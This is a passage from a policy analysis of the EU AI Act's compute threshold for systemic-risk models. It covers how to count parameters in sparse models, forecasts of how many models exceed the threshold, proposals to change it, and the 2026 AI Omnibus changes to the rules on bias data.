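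A model with 5 billion parameters, 500 million of them active, would count as general-purpose under the recital by its total parameters but not by its active ones. If it were trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 3 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 in the Commission's test. In practice, classification will usually depend on compute, unless the model's abilities make it an exception. The same ambiguity affects the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, but there the Commission can consider both counts.

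### Whether a correct count is a fair one

Counting active parameters gives the correct figure for the compute used in training. But the Act uses compute to estimate capability, and a sparse model appears to get more capability from each operation. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 was the strongest open base model at its release, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly twelve times as much as V3, so it is above the threshold while V3 is below it.

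This comparison cannot show how much of the advantage comes from sparsity, because V3 came out five months later and differed in its data and training methods. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect by training dense and sparse models under similar conditions.

In an early study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind tested three ways of routing tokens in models with up to hundreds of experts. Sparse models did better than dense ones with the same compute per token, but the advantage shrank as the models grew. But they trained every model on the same amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues also varied the length of training and the size of the experts, and found that the advantage of sparse models grows with scale.

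*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined how sparse a model should be by varying the share of inactive parameters while holding training compute fixed. Larger and sparser models reached lower prediction error. But on some tasks, such as reading comprehension, denser models did better than sparse ones with the same prediction error, perhaps because they do more computation on each token.

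The other study, *Towards Greater Leverage*, is by Tian, Chen and colleagues on the Ling team, which develops sparse models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained more than 300 models and measured how much more compute a dense model needs to match a sparse one. The sparse models' advantage grew as the share of active parameters fell and as the compute budget rose. To test their predictions, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, but the sparse model used less than a seventh of the compute.

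A sevenfold gain would put V3 over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since any factor above about three would be enough to raise its 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP past that point. But the Ling team's sparse model took only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, roughly a two-thousandth of the threshold, and nobody has published an equally controlled comparison near 10^25. Training a dense model of that size as a control would cost millions.

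### Active, total or effective parameters

Lawmakers could keep the active count, switch to total parameters, or adjust the active count to reflect the advantage of sparse models. This "effective" count would estimate the compute needed to train an equally capable dense model. One crude method uses the geometric mean of active and total parameters, but little evidence supports this rule of thumb.

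| Model | Active parameters | Geometric mean | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

All three models are below 10^25 FLOP in the first column and above it in the others, so each model's classification depends on the counting method.

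Anyone can download an open model and count its total parameters, whereas the number of active parameters depends on how the model runs. Using the total would also catch capable sparse models that the active count misses. But the result would no longer measure computation, which is what Article 51 refers to, and the Commission could not check it against records of chip use. It would also put V3 more than 50% above Llama 3.1 405B, although training V3 took far less computation. A developer that added experts would see its count rise in proportion, even if the model barely improved.

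An effective count comes closest to what the Act is meant to measure, but no single factor fits every model. The gain depends on the number and size of the experts and the length of training, and it probably differs between tasks. V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has 284 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. Before fine-tuning, it nearly matched V4-Pro on a school mathematics test, scoring 91% against 93%, but it scored only 30% against 55% on a test of factual knowledge. V4-Pro has more total and active parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it is consistent with the idea that a large total mainly helps a model store facts. A factor based on average performance would hide that difference. Providers and the Commission could also dispute the factor, as they could with effective compute in general.

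The argument for the active count is that it measures the computation actually performed in training. It agrees with the hardware method and treats an operation in a sparse model like any other. However, it lowers the regulatory burden on sparse models, and Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds can steer developers towards techniques that use less compute. The effect is probably small here, because developers already have a strong financial reason to choose sparse models. DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting the chips to train V3, a sparse model, at only $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

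On balance, the active count is the best basis for the presumption, and the Commission should say so in the next revision of its guidelines and include a sparse model among the worked examples. It should not treat a low compute figure as good evidence that a sparse model is weak. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, on its longest reasoning setting, performed about as well on reasoning tests as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Its main training run used only a quarter of the threshold compute. If a model like that belongs in the upper tier, the Commission will have to designate it, and can consider total parameters and test results alongside compute when doing so.

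## Where the threshold should lie and who should move it

Even if every provider counted compute the same way, the effect of the 10^25 FLOP threshold would change each year. More models pass it as developers train larger ones, and the models below it become more capable as methods improve. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the number without a new law. By December 2026 the Commission appeared not to have done so, although France, Germany and the outside experts who studied the threshold for its Joint Research Centre had all wanted a higher figure.

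### The power to change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", but the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary. The Act sets no deadline and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, no formula for automatic adjustment.

The paragraph names two developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper, so developers use more compute even for unremarkable models, which is a reason to raise it. The phrase "state of the art" probably supports raising it, because the compute used to train the most advanced models keeps growing.

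Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act alone but cannot amend it. In the Parliament, an objection needs a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720. In the Council, it needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany would therefore need many allies to stop a change they disliked, and they cannot force the Commission to adopt one. The Commission holds this power until August 2029, after which it is renewed automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it earlier.

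### Models above 10^25 FLOP

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2 from the American start-up Inflection AI, whose developer had officially reported passing the threshold. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it. Within a year, more than 30 models had passed the threshold, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI.

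| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 reported, 3 estimated, perhaps a handful more | Heim and Koessler |
| 30 December 2024 | About 20 | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| April 2025 | About 30 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more that might be above | Epoch AI |

All four figures rely on Epoch AI's database, taken at different dates, so they do not confirm one another. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, and today's total must be considerably higher.

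The list is also uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, and it gives no figure for eight. For some of the others, it inferred training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, and so put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Nine of the listed models are within a factor of two of 10^25. The method also assumes that compute and capability rise together, which critics of thresholds dispute.

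### Forecasts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP. It first projects each year's largest training run from investment, performance per dollar and the length of training. It then distributes compute across the other models in roughly the same pattern as in the past, and draws samples to estimate how many pass. The median scenario continues existing trends, with $200 billion invested in the largest cluster by 2030. Investment levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches about $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Versions that share a main training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, count as one model.

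*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also extrapolates past growth and covers both thresholds. In their Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues forecast only as far as August 2026.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | None stated | 25 to 2,007 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
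| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The first range is too wide to be very useful. Its top end is hard to believe, because in May 2025 Epoch AI knew of only about 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold a hundred times lower. The other two forecasts are reasonably consistent. If the number of models grew steadily between Epoch AI's median figures, there would be about 120 above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, which is within the range in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

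None of these is a forecast of the upper tier, because a model in that tier must also be general-purpose and on the EU market, and the Act may treat several versions that a developer sells separately as one model.

The number of models matters because the Commission has to supervise them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff as of July 2026. With 165 models, each of them would be responsible for four or five. The work may grow more slowly than the number of models, because the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and a company can reuse much of its risk assessment from one model to the next.

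### What should the threshold hold constant?

If the threshold is meant to cover every model at least as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it has to fall. With the compute needed for a given performance halving every 8.4 months, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Given the uncertainty in that rate, it could be anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The low end of that range is below the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose.

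If the aim is to keep the threshold at the same distance from the largest training runs, the threshold has to rise. Those runs grow by a factor of four to five each year, so it would be about 10^27 after three years. These two aims lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and the Commission has to choose between them before it can say whether 10^25 is too high or too low.

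The proposals so far are less extreme. Epoch AI estimates compute for 25 of its 33 models, which is enough to see what each proposal would have done in mid-2025.

| Threshold | Covered, of the 25 | Change from the current threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 25 | Adds DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B, Falcon 180B and many others |
| 10^25 (current) | 25 | None |
| 4.6 × 10^25 (a tenth of the largest run) | 6 | Releases GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both Mistral models, among others |
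| 10^26 | 2 | Also releases GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 4 Behemoth |

### Raising it to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the Commission can examine each one properly. In their view, a threshold of 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They add that a risk can shrink as society adapts, for instance because newer models help defend against what an older one can do.

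The higher threshold of 10^26 would exclude older models such as GPT-4, but in mid-2025 it would also have excluded GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were only a few months old. Of the models with a compute estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would have remained, though some without an estimate, such as OpenAI's o3, may have been above 10^26 too. That was well short of the target of 10 to 20 models. Epoch AI's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^26 reaches 10 at the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. On that forecast, the proposed threshold would have met its target for roughly the first eight months of 2026 and would already be due for another increase.

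The reviews are meant to deal with this by considering how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient methods have become. Because training compute roughly doubles every six months, each review would have to set the threshold for the models expected by the next review. Erben and colleagues also want the regulator to publish likely future ranges for the threshold, since a training run takes two to six months and a developer needs to know which rules will apply when it ends.

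Delegated acts may well be too slow for this timetable. The objection period alone takes three to six months, so one change might barely take effect before the next review began. A yearly increase that allowed for a year's growth would be easier to manage, but the threshold would be too high at first and too low later.

### Raising it for European developers

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex.

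Mistral is the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list, which estimates training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude both, but it would also exclude 21 models from non-EU developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and ByteDance, so it would be a poorly targeted way to help European companies. A threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 would be enough to exclude Mistral's two models.

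The relief might not last long either. If Mistral increased its training compute as fast as the leading developers, it would pass 10^26 about a year after Mistral Large 2. If it grew more slowly, it would stay outside the upper tier but fall behind its competitors. The better argument for France and Germany is that compliance costs a company of Mistral's size as much as one of Google's, so the burden on the smaller company is heavier. That would justify lighter duties for smaller companies more than a higher threshold for everyone.

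Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, was among the experts who also supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows providers to contest the presumption, but only "exceptionally", so the experts may have wanted an easier process. The Commission could then keep the current threshold and let providers of outdated models rebut the presumption, though someone would have to review their arguments.

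### Keeping or lowering it

The case against raising the threshold is that methods keep improving. At the 8.4-month rate, a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP today corresponds to one trained with about 2 × 10^27 in late 2023, some 90 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, the model lawmakers most wanted to cover. By this measure, even keeping the threshold at 10^25 relaxes it considerably.

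Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but also older, much weaker ones such as Falcon 180B, which took more compute to train than either. The Commission could exempt models developed before a certain date, but Erben and colleagues warn that this would complicate the rules considerably. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and expect a low one to burden research institutions and smaller developers most.

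A lower threshold might not cover the right models. Erben and colleagues describe a future in which developers keep an existing base model and improve it with further training that uses little compute. The model's total training compute would hardly change while its capabilities grew, so no compute threshold could separate the improved version from the original. They saw no sign of this when they wrote.

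Pistillo and Villalobos suggest letting regulators assume that distillation and similar methods save up to ten times the compute, and increase a model's counted compute to match. A small model trained on a large one's outputs with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 1.2 × 10^25 and enter the upper tier, while an ordinary model with the same compute stayed out. This seems better than lowering the threshold for everyone, although a factor of ten would be too high for many small models, and the Commission would have to know how developers trained their models.

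### Tying it to the largest training run

The Commission could also set the threshold relative to the leading models, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. The number would then rise without anyone having to decide when. Epoch AI estimates how many notable models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The historical median is three, and Epoch AI forecasts 11 by 2030 in its median scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. The median forecast is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues have in mind, and it grows much more slowly than the number of models above any fixed threshold.

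The weakness of this approach is that one company can move the threshold sharply. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised it ninefold at once. Models that had just entered the upper tier would have dropped out because xAI had trained a larger one. Basing the threshold on the trend across several leading models, which Erben and colleagues also mention, would avoid the largest jumps.

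Developers could also influence the threshold through what they disclose. A company that announced a very large training run would raise the threshold for its own smaller models. If it did not disclose the run, its smaller competitors would remain under heavier rules. Providers' confidential notifications would reduce this problem, but only for models on the EU market.

A relative threshold also doesn't account for better methods. A threshold of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP would have kept Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, in the upper tier but removed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

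In 2024, California's legislature tried to build adjustments to the threshold into a bill, which the governor vetoed. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an early draft that covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The compute needed to meet that test would have fallen automatically as methods improved. The version that passed required more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, so it would have stopped covering some models as compute became cheaper. A state agency could have updated the compute figure from 2027.

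A threshold that rises as leading models advance best fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. But the Commission would be notified of fewer models, because the same threshold triggers both the duty to notify and the duties in Article 55. It would be better to keep the notification threshold at 10^25 FLOP and apply the Article 55 duties from 10^26 FLOP or above. The Commission probably cannot do this by delegated act, since Article 51(3) lets it change the threshold but not set a separate one for each duty.

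### What the Commission has done

In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would tell member states on 18 September about its plan to update the threshold, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where their representatives coordinate on the Act. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

The threshold was still on the Commission's agenda the following February. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note in which the Commission listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The top priority was a legal act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission gave low priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether this meant doing no work on them in 2026. Reviewing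 the threshold while giving the criteria low priority is unfortunate, because a higher threshold would make designation, which relies on those criteria, more important.

Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the review had not led the Commission to promise a change, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

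The AI Omnibus left the threshold, the power to change it and the upper-tier duties as they were, although Parliament and Council could have changed the threshold directly while amending the Act. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) did not include the threshold among the five political questions still open in April. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain these provisions.

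The Commission therefore began enforcement in August with the threshold agreed in 2023. Waiting has some advantages. Providers have had to notify the Commission of their compute since August 2025, so it should now have better figures than any outsider, and a change just before enforcement would have unsettled companies that had already prepared. But every month of delay adds models to the upper tier. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office more work, including supervising AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group. According to one of its recitals, the Commission should provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

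### What the Omnibus changed for data

The Omnibus changed the data rules but not the compute rules. Article 10's exception had let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of models and of other AI systems, and to companies that use AI systems.

The company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are insufficient. Nobody else may have access to the sensitive data, and the company must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

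The supplier of the recruitment firm's language model could therefore use such data to check whether the model treats applicants from ethnic minorities worse. The supplier does not have to, because the part of Article 4a that covers models "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. If it does check, it cannot pass the sensitive data on to the firm.

The amended Article 25 gives the firm a little more help. It requires the firm and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply with the Act, and it does not exempt suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. The firm might then learn where the training data came from and how the model fails, but the supplier still has no duty to make the data suitable.
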